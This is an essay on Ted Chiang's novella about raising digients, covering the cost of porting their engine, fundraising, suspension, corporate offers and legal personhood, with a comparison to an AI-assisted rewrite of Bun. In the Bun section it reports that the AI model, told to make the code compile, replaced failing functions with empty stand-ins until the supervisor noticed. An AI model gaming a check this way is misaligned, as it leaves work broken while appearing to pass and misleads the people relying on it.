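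Having the source code helps because programmers can test one piece of Neuroblast on its own, without running a mind. Jax is also better off than the mouse, though Ana doesn't mention it, because the scan destroys the mouse, while a port would use a copy of Jax's checkpoint and leave the original safe in the private Data Earth. A failed port wouldn't kill him, though it might hurt a copy of him. But Ana's promise covers only the faults that tests can find, and eventually somebody has to run the first complete digient on the new engine. Jax doesn't pursue this and points out that she can't afford the port anyway.

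### Volunteers and quotes

The group looks for volunteers first. It posts announcements on open-source forums and holds open-house events in the private Data Earth so that programmers can meet the digients. After two months, only a handful of students are contributing. Most volunteer programmers want to work on something new, currently neural interfaces and nanomedical software. Genomic engines are out of fashion, and public repositories already hold scores of unfinished ones. The students have so little spare time that Real Space will be obsolete before they finish the port.

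Derek also asks developers experienced with genomic engines for quotes. He finds their estimates reasonable for such a complex project and thinks a company with several hundred thousand customers would be right to go ahead, but the price is staggering for about twenty owners.

Chiang never gives the price of the port. Ana later thinks of it as the biggest expense of her life, which suggests a large sum but doesn't narrow it down much. The table uses an invented figure of $2 million, roughly the cost of ten programmers for a year at $200,000 each, a salary that is also invented.

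| People sharing an invented bill of $2 million | Cost each |
|---|---|
| 300,000 customers | $6.67 |
| 100,000 customers, as many as Blue Gamma had in its first year | $20 |
| 20 owners | $100,000 |
| 19 owners | $105,263 |
| 10 owners | $200,000 |

Porting the engine costs the same however many digients use it, because programmers write the port once and copying it costs almost nothing. A port can therefore be a sensible purchase for a company but ruinous for the people who care most about having it. The twenty owners need a port no more expensive than the one Blue Gamma would have needed, but they have very few people to share the cost.

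Stuart Gust calculates an equal share, posts it on the forum and asks how many members could afford it. Ana thinks this only makes people anxious. The question is reasonable, though, because each share depends on how many members can pay. If only ten of the twenty could pay $100,000, those ten would owe $200,000 each, and some of them would presumably have to drop out too. The group later briefly reconsiders paying out of its own pockets and decides it clearly isn't feasible.

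A quote may also be too low. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, from the engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that a rewrite programmers expect to finish in nine months can take more than two years. A large company might absorb an overrun like that, but twenty people who had already spent their savings would be left with an unfinished engine.

### Charity and donations

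Ana has lunch with a friend of a friend who has raised money for wildlife sanctuaries. The woman doesn't think the group can qualify for nonprofit status, because it wants to help only a specific set of individuals. Nobody in the novella formally applies for the status.

Derek starts to object that anyone could use the new engine, then stops. The archived digients, probably millions of them, wouldn't benefit unless somebody was willing to raise them, so the owners can't honestly claim to be working on their behalf. The owners could have founded a charity to wake stored digients and find them homes, but the volunteer shelters in Blue Gamma's time had already failed at that.

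The group can still ask for donations without nonprofit status. The fundraiser advises the owners to tell a story that arouses sympathy for the digients, as some zoos do when they need to pay for an elephant's surgery. Publicity might also attract more volunteers. Derek finds plenty of charming footage of Marco and Polo when they were young, but is less sure about the recent videos. Some years earlier he had worked on a modification to make the digients' bodies and faces look more mature, so that their owners would take them more seriously, but a fundraising campaign needs them to look young and appealing.

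Two months later, donations are still low. People who give to charity are tired of hearing about endangered natural species, let alone artificial ones, and digients are less photogenic than dolphins. The campaign is also harder than the zoos' because most people can see that a sick elephant is suffering, but a donor has to accept that Jax can suffer before caring about his boredom.

Jax offers to take out a loan and repay it when he has a job, but Ana tells him to leave the worrying to her. He has no legal standing to sign a loan and no income to repay it, though the group has recently been asking companies for a very similar arrangement.

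### One payment for everyone

All the owners would benefit from the port whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

The group checks who owns each digient before converting it, so it could also turn away owners who hadn't contributed. That would hurt the contributors too, because they mainly want company for their digients, and Jax's life would hardly improve if Ana left Marco and Polo behind. The owners could also promise their shares on condition that everyone else did the same, so that nobody risked paying alone. But such an agreement helps only people who have the money and are holding back. Nobody in the novella seems to be holding back, and even a fair share is more than the owners can afford.

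Free riding matters more outside the group. If twenty thousand former customers gave $100 each, they would cover the invented bill and could then wake their old digients in a busy world whenever they liked. Few of them seem likely to do this. Most suspended their digients because they had tired of them, and those who might want to return one day have no need to pay now.

Felix Radcliffe wants the port as much as Ana does, but for different reasons. Most of the hobbyists who began the Xenotherian project gave up years ago, exhausted by inventing an alien culture. Those who remain have become obsessive, and as far as Derek can tell, most are unemployed and live with their parents. Felix is the only one willing to contact outsiders. He has no money to offer, but he hopes that anthropologists and exobiologists, who study the possibility of alien life, will want to observe the Xenotherians enough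 to pay for the port. He shows them a video to get them interested.

Derek doubts that scientists will pay for the port, since the Xenotherians aren't really aliens. He thinks Felix would do better with game companies that need aliens for their worlds, but he lets Felix go ahead as long as he doesn't approach anyone the user group is already asking. Derek has watched some video of the Xenotherians and understood nothing. Ana suggests that this might make them more interesting, which amuses Derek after all the work Blue Gamma put into making digients appealing. No scientist in the novella offers any money.

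Derek's contract eventually pays for the port for the whole group, including Ana, who had argued against the contract. A copy of Marco bears the consequences. Once the port is funded, Felix sends everyone a triumphant countdown to humanity's first contact with the Xenotherians.

### An adapter instead

Nobody in the novella asks whether Neuroblast needs a full rewrite. A cheaper possibility is an adapter, a program that translates between old software and a new platform. The owners would run Neuroblast unchanged on their own computers. The adapter would convert the view from Jax's position in Real Space into the form that Data Earth used and pass it to Neuroblast. It would then turn his movements into movements of a Real Space avatar.

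Chiang's story gives good evidence that this could work. SaruMech's robot body does the same job for the physical world, with cameras, touch sensors and motors in place of Data Earth's simulated ones, while Jax's mind runs somewhere else. A toy company managed to build it, and it worked without Data Earth during the breach. After about a week of practice in an avatar with the same proportions, Jax accepted the robot as his own body almost immediately.

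His failure at the keyboard is only weak evidence against the idea, because his complaint was about steering an avatar from outside. With an adapter, he would see through the avatar's eyes and move its limbs as he moves his own.

An adapter would also remove most of the danger that worries Jax. His mind would keep running on the same engine, so the owners wouldn't have to convert his checkpoint or wonder whether the new code had damaged him. Because he would run on Ana's computer, people in Real Space would presumably find it harder to copy him.

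The main difficulty with an adapter is that Viswa Media decides what Real Space sends to outside software. Human customers need pictures and sound, but a digient inside the platform presumably gets more, such as a signal when it touches something. If Viswa sent only pictures and sound, Jax might be unable to feel the objects he picked up, though he could barely feel surfaces in Data Earth either. An adapter would also need repairs whenever Real Space changed, but so would a port.

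The premise looks weak here, although Derek talked to developers who knew genomic engines, and one of them might have mentioned an easier way if there had been one. If an adapter cost a tenth of the invented bill, twenty owners would owe $10,000 each. People who have paid for tutors for years could perhaps manage that, and their predicament would be much less severe.

### The Bun rewrite

Chiang also assumes that rewriting an engine takes many hours of skilled human work. The only digient he shows writing real code is Lolly, who is no better than any other novice. AI systems can now do far more than she can.

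Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using one to rewrite Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript and includes several other tools for web developers. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, in Zig, a programming language in which programmers mostly have to release memory themselves. Their mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand, and says he would never have done it that way.

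Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, which it turned into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set it to work on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once. One would write a piece of code, two others would look for faults in it, and another would correct them. The first complete draft produced about 16,000 errors when the instances tried to compile it into a program that could run. Once it ran, they worked through the failing tests. The job took eleven days from the start until Sumner accepted the new code, and he was the only engineer supervising it.

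Sumner puts the cost of porting Bun from Zig to Rust at about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Split among twenty owners, that would be $8,250 each. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* calls this sum the API bill, but Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that Anthropic's employees don't have to pay for their own use. The figure also leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after he accepted the code, including eleven rounds of security review.

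Sumner's employer makes the model, so he has an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new Bun since June. Willison provided some outside support for this when he found a version number in his own copy of Claude Code that Bun had not yet officially released.

Porting Neuroblast would be harder in some ways than rewriting Bun. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, whereas Ana is a tester and Derek an animator, so they would have to hire a supervisor. Bun also stayed on the same operating systems and had to do exactly what it did before in another language, but Neuroblast has to work in a different virtual world.

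Above all, Sumner already had a test suite with more than a million checks. It was written in a language that didn't depend on Zig, so he could run it unchanged on the new version and see what was still broken. Chiang doesn't say whether the released Neuroblast code comes with any tests. Any that relied on Data Earth would need rewriting too, and somebody would have to decide what the right answers were in Real Space.

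AI coding has undermined the novella's assumption that a small group can't afford the programming. A group like Ana's could now probably get a first version of a new engine for far less than a professional team would have charged in 2010, but it would be harder to find out whether the engine could run Jax safely.

### What a test can show about a mind

Every test in Bun's suite passed before Sumner accepted the new code, but people still found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Sumner has since fixed all 19.

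One of the faults was in Bun's list of long file names. The old version had room for about 8.4 million, but a temporary number left in the new code cut the limit to 270,272. The tests didn't reveal the mistake, but some real projects reached the limit and Bun crashed. A similar mistake in a port of Neuroblast might affect something that builds up with experience, such as memories. A newly created digient would run perfectly, and so might one a few years old, but Jax, who has more than a decade of experience, would go over the limit.

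At one stage, when told to make all the code compile, the model also replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed his instructions. An empty function in Bun usually makes some feature visibly fail, but in a digient it might mean that he no longer enjoyed dancing, which his owner could easily put down to a passing mood.

Bun's developers generally know what their program should do with a given input, but nobody has a list of what Jax ought to say next. The owners could instead load one checkpoint into both engines, give the two copies of Jax identical sights and sounds, and compare them. If the copies stayed identical for days, that would be good evidence that the port had worked. They would probably diverge, though, because small differences in timing or rounding tend to grow, and a copy that diverges isn't necessarily damaged. Even on an unchanged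 engine, Coco's two restarts from a checkpoint went differently. The owners would have to tell ordinary variation from harm, using only experiences that both worlds can supply.

Some harm would also take a long time to appear. If the new engine made Jax learn slightly less from each experience, he might seem normal for months. Similarly, only years of use could have shown whether Blue Gamma's docile breed stayed docile.

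The comparison would also mean waking two complete copies of Jax. Ana can say that test suites feel nothing because each test runs only a small part of a digient. A test that runs more of a digient gives better evidence about whether Jax has survived, but whatever it runs is also more likely to be able to suffer. The owners could limit the harm by keeping the first runs short and stopping at any sign of distress, but they would still have to wake somebody on the new engine before they knew what it was like to live on it.

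## Suspension while the money is sought

Until somebody pays for the port, the owners have to decide whether to keep their digients running or suspend them. Most people who owned a Neuroblast digient have suspended it, many of them years ago, some when Data Earth closed, and others a little later, once they saw how empty the private copy was. The twenty or so owners left in the user group keep their digients, including Jax, Marco, Polo and Lolly, running. Felix Radcliffe and his fellow hobbyists keep the Xenotherians running on Data Mars. Ana suspends Jax only once in the novella, for part of an evening during the breach.

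### The argument on the forum

After two months in which donations have barely come in, Stuart Gust reluctantly suggests suspending all the digients for a year or so, until the group has the money. He doesn't give a reason, but it's easy to guess. Confinement is wearing the digients down, and a suspended digient doesn't feel anything. Suspension would also save some money, because storing a digient costs almost nothing and its owner could stop paying tutors. If each of the twenty owners spent $5,000 a year on lessons, which is another invented figure, a year's suspension would save $100,000, or a twentieth of the invented $2 million bill.

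Derek replies that when people suspend their digients, "Temporary becomes indefinite becomes permanent." Ana agrees, saying she has never heard of an owner restarting a digient after more than six months. Stuart answers that those owners had grown tired of their digients, whereas the group's members would miss theirs every day and so would be motivated to raise the money. Ana tells him to suspend his own digient, Zaff, if he thinks it will motivate him, but says that keeping Jax awake is what motivates her.

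Stuart is right to question Ana's evidence. Most long-suspended digients belonged to people who had lost interest, so their failure to come back is weak evidence of what owners who have stayed for a decade would do. But he's wrong if he thinks everyone who suspended a digient was tired of it. After the breach, many owners suspended theirs because they couldn't bear to think about what strangers were doing to copies. The people who left after seeing the private Data Earth seem to have been discouraged rather than bored.

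Even so, these departures don't prove Ana right. The owners who left after the breach meant to stop for good, so their leaving doesn't show that a temporary suspension tends to become permanent. Those who left because of the closure had been gone for only about half a year when she asked her question.

Carlton, a former beta tester for Blue Gamma, is the only person in the novella who clearly takes a break and returns. While the company is still in business, he suspends his digient, Tibo, for about a month, then tells Ana that he just needed a break and is ready to give Tibo the attention he needs. About three years later, Ana notes that Tibo hasn't been around in months. Tibo was one of the oldest digients apart from the mascots, so Carlton had put in more time than most owners. If anything, this favours Ana's view, but it is a single case, and Carlton did come back the first time.

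Ana's argument about motivation is stronger than her statistics. Stuart assumes that people who miss someone will do something about it. When Blue Gamma closed, more than five years after Ana's zoo did, she still teared up over her apes, but missing them hadn't led her to work with apes again. An awake digient wants something from its owner every day. An owner who suspends it gets her evenings back, and she can restart it only by giving them up again.

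The people an owner lives with may also get used to the free evenings. Derek's former wife, Wendy, never understood why he didn't suspend Marco and Polo whenever it was convenient, and he thought she would welcome an excuse to suspend them indefinitely. Gordon notes that a digient can be turned off for a short time or forever. The act is the same either way, and how long the suspension lasts depends on what the owner does afterwards, when the digient can no longer ask for anything.

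To keep the suspension from continuing by default, the owners could have had a program restart every digient on a date agreed in advance, whether or not the money had come in. Anyone who wanted to continue the suspension would then have had to suspend their digient again. Alexander and Simon (2026) propose a similar safeguard in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, where they argue that US law could require an off-switch even for future AI systems that counted as persons. The switch would suspend a system reversibly and save its state, and the suspension would be subject to periodic or continual safety review. They compare this to quarantine and pre-trial detention, which the law already allows. Stuart's plan keeps the saved state but has no review. "A year or so" isn't a date, and nobody would have to justify a second year. A quarantine can end when the danger has passed, but Stuart's suspension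 would end when somebody found the money, which nobody has offered at that point.

The owners could also suspend the digients for six days a week and wake them on the seventh, though nobody in the novella suggests this. The digients would then experience only 52 days in a year of waiting, and the owners would have more time for fundraising without losing the habit of looking after them.

Stuart's plan would also have kept potential funders from meeting the digients. Not long after the argument, Felix brings two visitors into the private Data Earth, where they talk to Marco and Polo, and their company eventually pays for the port. Ana couldn't have known this would happen, but the group was looking for outside support, and strangers were more likely to take an interest in the digients if they could meet them.

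### A missed month

Nobody in the forum argument mentions what the digients would prefer, and the digients have no access to the forum. But they have had views on suspension since they were young, starting with Tibo.

When Tibo comes back from his month away, Jax tells him about a field trip to the zoo. Tibo argues that the trip was to a mall, because he is thinking of the previous month's trip, which for him was yesterday. Jax explains that Tibo has been suspended, but Tibo doesn't believe it until Marco and Lolly tell him too, and then he is sad. Ana assumes he is sad about missing the zoo, but Jax corrects her: "Sad missed month." This is the closest Chiang comes to the kind of reveal Wolfe describes in earlier stories about software minds, and readers get it second-hand from Jax, who is still learning to make sentences.

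Tibo needed three witnesses because he couldn't detect the gap himself. Alexander and Simon observe that digital systems work in clock cycles and so are always pausing very briefly, which makes a suspension just a longer pause. That seems right about how suspension feels, since Tibo noticed the missing month no more than he notices the gap between two steps of a computation. But he was upset to learn that his friends had lived through a month without him.

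Ana doesn't take this into account a year later, when Blue Gamma closes and she concludes that suspending the mascots would cause suffering only to their trainers. She is thinking of the fact that a digient feels nothing while it is suspended. She leaves out what it loses during that time and how it might feel about the loss after it wakes up.

Jax reacted to Tibo's experience straight away by telling Ana that he didn't want to be suspended or miss a month, and asking her to confirm that she wouldn't do it. She said she wouldn't, and was embarrassed by how glad she was that he didn't yet know how to ask for a promise. She comforted herself that Blue Gamma would almost certainly suspend all the mascots together, so none of them would wake to find that the others had gone on without him.

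Stuart's plan would have had the same advantage if every owner had joined in. But Jax now also has human friends who dance tetrabrake, and they would have kept dancing in Real Space while he was suspended for a year. He is already losing touch with them, and after a year without contact they might have forgotten him.

Marco and Polo once asked for something that looks similar. About a year before Real Space became popular, they had a big fight over whether it was fair that Marco was older, and days later they were still furious. They asked Derek to roll them back to the week before, so that the fight would never have happened. He had never heard of a digient asking for this before. He refused and told them they would have to deal with it, though he wasn't sure he was right. About two years later they were plotting together to get him into trouble, so they had evidently made up.

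A rollback would have deleted a week that the quarreling digients had already lived, whereas a suspension leaves a digient's past alone and makes it miss what happens next. Both let a digient escape a bad stretch without living through it to the end. Derek's refusal worked because time and company were enough to end the quarrel, but Jax can't end his confinement by getting used to it.

Jax briefly changes his mind about suspension a few days after the forum argument. As he and Ana walk through a deserted medieval square in the game continent she has brought him to see, he says he sometimes wishes he could be suspended and restarted when he can enter Real Space, so that it would feel as if no time had passed. He must have thought of it himself. The idea frightened him as a child, when a missed month meant missing field trips, but now he has much less to miss.

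Ana asks Jax if he really wants to be suspended. "Not really," he says. He wants to stay awake and know what is happening, but he gets frustrated. Then he asks whether she sometimes wishes she didn't have to take care of him. She tells him that her life might be simpler without him but wouldn't be as happy, and that she loves him.

Jax may take it back to please Ana. He depends on her for everything, and his next question suggests that he connects being suspended with being a burden. But he gave much the same reason when Tibo returned, and he had nothing to be tactful about then, so he probably means it. It's a better reason for keeping him awake than the ones Ana gave on the forum, which were about her own motivation.

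### Ten years in storage

Jeremy Brauer, the visitor from the robot company, bought Fitz, a copy of the Jax mascot, as soon as Blue Gamma's digients went on sale, but Fitz ran for only a year. By the time Brauer mentions him to Ana, Fitz must have been in storage for nine or ten years. She thinks that somewhere there is a baby version of Jax who knows this man as his owner.

Brauer doesn't fit Stuart's description of the owner who got tired. He says he wasn't so much bored as aware of Fitz's limitations, since it would have taken forever for Fitz to do any useful work. He has now met the original Jax, the mascot that Fitz was copied from, and seen the musical instrument Jax built. He says he is impressed, but even after seeing what Fitz might have become, he doesn't wonder aloud about restarting him.

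Fitz has come to no harm in those years and has cost almost nothing to keep, but he has also learned nothing, so he would still need about a decade of company to catch up with Jax. If Brauer restarted him today, Fitz would think it was the day he was suspended. Tibo came back to a playground full of friends after missing one month, but Fitz would have missed more than a hundred months, and his playmates, if anyone still had them running, would be far ahead of him.

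To restart Fitz, Brauer would need a working engine, a world for him to live in and a reason to do it. The engine is the easiest of these for now, because Neuroblast still runs and its source code is public. But Blue Gamma kept developing it for about three years after Brauer stopped running Fitz, and Chiang doesn't say whether the latest version can load a state saved in the first year. After the port, Brauer would have to convert Fitz's checkpoint with the group's program. The group has presumably tested that program on the digients it cares about, which were all running until recently, so it could easily miss a fault that affects only very old checkpoints.

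The only world left is the private Data Earth, which exists because twenty owners need it. When their digients move to Real Space, the owners will have little reason to maintain it. They could store a copy as cheaply as they store a digient, but running it later would require compatible computers, and computers change too.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses the closure of Data Earth to illustrate what happens when a company stops supporting a product. It notes that AI companions depend on infrastructure and software support, which cost money to maintain and can each be a single point of failure. The owner of a running digient notices a failure immediately. Ana had to find Jax somewhere to live when Data Earth closed, and getting Neuroblast's source code released was part of that effort. The owners of suspended digients had no such emergency. People who kept their own digients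 awake have done nearly all the work needed to restart Fitz. If everyone had accepted Stuart's plan, a program might have stopped working during the year without anyone finding out until they tried to wake Zaff or Jax.

The willing person is the hardest to replace, because Brauer's interest in Fitz can't be copied the way code can. Brauer lost interest while the engine and the world were both still in excellent condition. Volunteers at the shelters had already found that strangers rarely took on somebody else's digient for long. A company may have its own reasons for opening old checkpoints, but the makers of an appointment program who restarted early versions of the personal assistant Andro did so to retrain them into a product.

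The user group's ownership check would also keep Fitz out of Real Space unless Brauer, who stopped running him after a year, came forward, proved that he is the owner and agreed to look after him.

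## The companies asked to pay for the port

The owners have kept their digients awake but have raised very little in donations, so they turn to companies. Few companies would have listened before Andro, the Sophonce personal assistant who would work only for Bryce Talbot, the man who had trained him. VirlFriday, which makes appointment software, first tried to fool copies of Andro with a filter that made each new owner look and sound like Talbot. The disguise never worked for more than a couple of hours, and the executives testing the copies had to shut them down because they kept looking for Talbot. VirlFriday then hired Talbot to retrain Andro from earlier checkpoints. After several years he raised a version who would work for anybody, and VirlFriday has sold hundreds of thousands of copies. Several other companies now want a digient like Andro.

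### Polytope and the patch

One of these companies, Polytope, has announced an enormous breeding programme. The user group asks it to pay for the port in return for a percentage of whatever the digients earn, for ever. The offer resembles the loan that Jax suggests to Ana, but a lender expects repayment, while Polytope would get nothing unless the digients found paid work, which none of them has ever had. Polytope refuses because it wants only Sophonce digients, whose obsessive focus it considers necessary for replacing ordinary software.

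The offer complicates Yaziji's picture of Ana as someone unwilling to commodify Jax. She would never sell him, but she belongs to a group that was ready to sell a permanent share of his wages before he had earned any. Jax thinks of the loan by himself, so he probably doesn't know about the offer.

Polytope later offers Ana a job leading the team that trains its Sophonce digients. The salary is high, the signing bonus is so large she can hardly believe it, and Polytope guarantees her three years' employment. But all its trainers have to wear InstantRapport, a skin patch that releases a mixture of oxytocin (a hormone involved in bonding) and an opioid whenever the wearer is with a particular person. People use it to repair marriages and strained parent-child relationships, and pharmacies have recently begun selling it without a prescription. Derek knows plenty of people who take drugs to work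 better, but no employer has ever required it.

Polytope has the rule because a digient becomes useful only if someone spends time with it. Ana knows from her own work that affection gives a trainer patience when she most needs it, but hardly anyone feels affection for a Sophonce digient, so Polytope induces it chemically. Chiang told Onyebuchi, in *Ted Chiang Uses Science to Illuminate the Human Condition*, that a line in the novella about raising the Xenotherians is about whether anyone can bring up a conscious being well without an emotional connection.

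Ana thinks Blue Gamma's approach was more ethical than Polytope's and worked better. Blue Gamma bred digients that people would love, and some of those people gave them years of attention. Polytope starts with digients that are hard to love and requires its staff to take a drug that makes them attached. When Ana suggests an approach closer to Blue Gamma's, Polytope isn't interested. The drug requirement also insults her, because she has as much experience with digients as anyone in the world and believes a professional can train an animal or a digient without being in love with it.

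The drug patch may not solve Polytope's problem. VirlFriday had trouble with Andro because he was devoted to Talbot. The patch makes trainers devoted to their digients, but it won't stop a digient from becoming attached to its trainer. Polytope might then need several more years to raise a digient that would accept a customer.

Ana considers the job anyway because it would put her near people who could pay for the port. She could log into the private Data Earth from work, or bring Jax in wearing his robot body, until the managers saw how versatile a Neuroblast digient can be. Derek points out that they might forbid her to spend work time with Jax. She is confident that no Sophonce digient could replace Jax in her affections, but she admits that the drug patch would affect her feelings regardless. Her boyfriend, Kyle, dislikes the patch and thinks the odds are too poor to justify it. He has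 a point about the odds, since Polytope has already turned down the Neuroblast digients twice, first as an investment and then as a replacement for its own.

Ana never turns the job down, though Yaziji writes that she eventually does. When her last alternative fails, she sees the job as the only option left and decides that if she has to choose between Kyle and Jax, she will choose Jax.

### Exponential Appliances

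The last other company Ana hopes will pay is Exponential Appliances, which makes household robots. Its programmers code the robots' skills instead of teaching them, and the robots aren't conscious in any meaningful sense. The company advertises each new version as a step closer to a butler who is loyal and attentive from the moment he's switched on. The profits fund a research division that is trying to create a superhuman intellect with no emotions and no body. Jeremy Brauer, who once owned Fitz, works in this division with Frank Pearson. Ana invites them to the private Data Earth but soon suspects they came mainly out of nostalgia.

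She presents the digients as a way for Exponential to get the genius it wants, since they are too wilful to be butlers. Jax demonstrates his synthesizer, Marco explains a puzzle game he has designed for people to play together or against each other, and Lolly shows the program she is writing. Brauer is most interested in Lolly, but is visibly disappointed to learn that being software gives her no special talent for writing it.

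Ana argues that a genome that can produce Jax can also produce an Alan Turing, and that a society of educated digients could one day run at hothouse speed and improve on itself. She says the port would be cheap compared with paying people to raise another breed for as long as the owners have raised theirs. Brauer answers that Jax may already have reached his limit, and that even if he hasn't, nobody knows how many more slow generations it would take to produce a Turing. He says she is asking Exponential to educate a handful of teenagers in the hope that they will found a nation of geniuses.

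Pearson then asks whether superintelligence is really why she wants the port. Ana decides not to lie and says she wants Jax to have a fuller life. He asks whether she and Jax would like Jax to become a corporation one day, with some kind of legal personhood. She says yes, and Pearson ends the discussion, telling her, "We aren't looking for superintelligent employees, we're looking for superintelligent products."

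Whether digients are products or employees matters to Pearson because of the money. If Exponential owned a brilliant digient, it could sell a million copies and keep the proceeds. If the digient were an employee, it would expect wages and could resign or refuse a task. Pearson says that the profits from products might have justified the risk of the port, but that the return on employees wouldn't. Wolfe remarks that Chiang might as easily have called the novella "The Lifecycle of Software Products".

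### What a copy has lived through

Ana thinks of an answer to Pearson but doesn't say it. She believes Exponential wants something impossible, a thing that responds like a person but that nobody has any obligations to. Jax can find his way in the real world, solve unfamiliar problems creatively and perhaps make decisions that somebody could rely on. He can do this because of the years he has lived, and those years can't be compressed.

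A company can copy Jax's checkpoint for almost nothing, but each copy has all of Jax's experience. It has seen the world for the first time, had some hopes come true and others fail, and learned how it feels to lie and to be lied to. Each copy therefore deserves some respect, which Exponential is not in a position to give.

Ana's argument depends partly on the factual claim that an AI can't acquire this kind of judgement without years of lived experience. Andro doesn't refute it, because he also took years to raise and he only manages appointments. But he does show that companies can ignore her conclusion. By her reasoning, each of the hundreds of thousands of Andros deserves respect, but VirlFriday sells them anyway. The AI system that rewrote Bun is a harder case for her argument, because nobody raised it. Exponential might now be able to buy the programming it hoped for from an AI that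 nobody had to raise, although that falls well short of the all-round judgement Ana has in mind.

The other part of the argument is moral, and it depends on the copy having really felt its hopes and disappointments. If it hasn't, its checkpoint is only a record of training, which a chess program can also have. In the story, Chiang settles this by making the digients conscious. A company dealing with a real machine wouldn't know whether it felt anything, and would have a financial reason to assume that it didn't.

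### Voyl, Incorporated

Incorporation puts Pearson off because a corporation is a legal person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Artificial-life hobbyists in the novella don't expect the courts to protect digients as a class. They reason that courts haven't stopped shelters from killing dogs in enormous numbers, even though people love dogs, so courts are unlikely to help creatures without a heartbeat. But an owner can file articles of incorporation for a single digient and rely on the large body of law that already gives rights to companies.

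The lawyer Gerald Hecht is the first to incorporate a digient. His Sophonce digient, Voyl, pays taxes as the Voyl Corporation. Hecht makes the decisions as director for now, but he is teaching Voyl business law and insists that Voyl will eventually decide everything himself, with the director as a formality. Hecht has the money for a court battle and invites people to challenge him, but nobody does. To many people it looks like a stunt because of his press releases. Derek wants a court to rule on the arrangement before he incorporates Marco and Polo. He also worries that nobody helps incorporated digients to live independently, as some organisations help people with Down syndrome.

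Chiang told Onyebuchi that the story asks how to get legal protection for a nonhuman being that can suffer. He said that all attempts to have courts recognise chimpanzees as legal persons had failed, while corporations had many of the rights that people associate with human beings. He didn't think corporate personhood offered exactly the protections that animal-rights advocates want, but thought it might be worth trying if anybody ever made conscious software. He was glad nobody knew how to make it, because he was sure people would make it suffer.

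Hecht's plan has some support in real law. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that American statutes on business entities, particularly those on limited liability companies, can already let software own property and enter contracts. He is replying to critics who expect the courts to find a way to prevent this. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls the arrangement "legal personhood by proxy" and points out that a corporation can't decide anything without a board, whose members some states require to be natural persons, meaning humans. In those states Hecht could follow Voyl's instructions but couldn't make Voyl a director.

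Liebman (2026) reports in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes forbidding courts, agencies and lawmakers to recognise artificial intelligence, animals or nature as legal persons. He considers such a backlash virtually inevitable and expects similar debates elsewhere. Such a statute would clearly stop a court from declaring Jax a person. It seems less likely to affect the Voyl Corporation, where the legal person is the company, unless someone argued that the company was only a disguise for Voyl.

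Incorporation also doesn't settle who makes the decisions. When Derek tells Marco and Polo that they aren't old enough to become corporations, Polo objects that they are older than Voyl. No law sets an age of majority for digients, so Derek has to choose one, and he is tempted to wait until they agree with him. Marco, who already has a particular decision in mind, notices this. He says that a corporation is free to make its own mistakes, and that "I can be ready even if I not agree you." Derek concedes the point. The user group had already concluded that legal personhood would be mere wordplay unless it gave a digient some autonomy.

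### What Binary Desire would pay for

Binary Desire, which makes physical and virtual sex dolls, made its proposal to the owners a month before Ana meets Exponential. Other companies in the business usually take a public-domain digient and edit its reward map to suit its owner. Some have asked to buy copies of the group's digients, and the group has agreed to ignore all such requests. But Felix Radcliffe lets two Binary Desire employees into the private Data Earth, where they talk to Marco and Polo. He had first shown them his Xenotherians, without success. Derek bans the visitors. The company then offers to pay the owners just to listen to a presentation, and they need the money.

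The presenter is Chase, whose first name changes from Jennifer to Janelle in the first edition. She says her company, Binary Desire, wants nonhuman partners with real personalities rather than pets trained to perform, and is prepared to spend at least two years training them. Neuroblast digients have no sexuality, so the company would have to add one. It would then bond each digient with one customer by strengthening the digient's emotional response to that person until it fell in love. The developers have studied the attachments formed by digients in the shelters, and believe they can induce similar ones in older digients. Chase expects this to take months for each customer. If an adjustment didn't work, the company would roll the digient back to a checkpoint and try another.

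| Party | What the deal gives them |
|---|---|
| Every owner in the group | A port of Neuroblast to Real Space, with Binary Desire paying the whole cost |
| Binary Desire | Non-exclusive rights to the digient, so that it can edit and sell copies |
| The owner who signs | The right to go on making and selling copies that don't compete with Binary Desire's, and royalties if its copies sell well |
| The copies | Their pain circuit-breakers, protected by access control, and a guarantee against any use except noncoercive sex |
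| The customers | The freedom to incorporate the copies they buy, as Chase later tells Derek |

Chase warns the owners to read the small print if another company approaches them, because it will probably include a right to resell the digients with their circuit-breakers disabled. The digients could then end up at a company like Edgeplayer, which has a torture chamber. She says Binary Desire's own lawyers wanted that clause, but the company overruled them.

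This is a better promise than the owners are likely to get elsewhere, but it may be hard to keep. Binary Desire would be relying on access controls, which had failed to protect Nyyti in Data Earth. The owners could sue over a breach only if they found out about it, and they might not, because the copies would be in customers' homes. Binary Desire might also close, as Blue Gamma and SaruMech did, leaving nobody to maintain the safeguards.

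### Chase and Ana on coercion

Chase asks whether the sexual aspect troubles the owners. Ana hesitates and says it's the coercion, because the digients would have no choice about what they enjoyed. Chase replies that people have no choice either. As a girl she had no interest in kissing boys, and she would have stayed that way if it had been up to her. She says puberty makes people sexual whether they like it or not and leaves some of them with desires that cause lifelong grief, whereas a digient would be sure of a compatible partner.

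She is right that nobody consents to puberty. But puberty gives people desires without determining whom they will desire, and they can still turn down anyone who asks. A customer of Binary Desire would be paying for a digient that wanted him in particular.

Ana then protests that the digients' feelings wouldn't be real, and regrets it at once. Chase asks why a sexual connection should be less real than the one between Ana and Jax, and she can't answer. Afterwards she wonders whether she has any argument beyond distaste. She remembers a zoo trainer who lost his job over a sexual relationship with an orangutan and whose grief at the animal's death was plainly sincere. She still can't explain why an animal's limited consent is enough for keeping it as a pet but not for having sex with it.

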